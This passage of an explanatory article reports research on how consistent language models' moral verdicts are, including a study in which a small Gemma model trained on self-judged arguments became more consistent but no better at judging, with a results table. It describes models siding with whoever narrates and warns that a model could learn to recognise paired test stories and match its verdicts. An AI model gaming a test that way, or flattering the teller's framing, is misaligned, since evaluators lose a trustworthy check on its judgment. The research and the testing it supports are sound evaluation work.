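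The way the researchers asked for a verdict mattered even more. They compared three arrangements, such as asking for the explanation before the verdict or moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt. A model gave the same verdict under all three in only 35.7% of cases. The answer a parent gets about the diary could therefore depend on how the app's designers arranged the prompt.

A model can also pass such checks by repeating the same mistake every time, and *Consistency Is Not Validity* shows how far consistency and good judgment can come apart. The researchers had a small Gemma model write eight competing arguments about each dilemma from the novels, and rewarded the ones that the same model judged to be best. They then tested it on other moral questions:

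| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options were reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identified the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model's answers became much more consistent when the options were reordered, but it still agreed with whichever side was telling the story almost half the time, and it became slightly worse at understanding fables. Its arguments also used "must" and "should" more often, whichever ethical theory it had been told to argue from. A developer who tested only the order of the options would have thought its moral judgment had improved.

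The researchers trained only one small model and ran each version of the training once. They found that four well-chosen examples in the prompt reduced changes of verdict to 2.1% without any training, so this kind of consistency is easy to produce.

Telling the story from both sides was the harder test, and the more useful one for the diary. It would lose much of its value if developers trained models to pass it, for the same reason that a reader's approval loses value when models are trained to win it. A model could learn to recognise paired stories and give them matching verdicts. Developers could guard against this by reserving some kinds of rewording for testing.

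A parent can run a small version of the test. After reading the model's case for opening the diary, they can start a new conversation, describe the same facts from the teenager's point of view, and ask whether the parent was wrong to read it. A model trained to convince will probably produce a convincing answer both times, but the second answer may include the promise that the first one left out.
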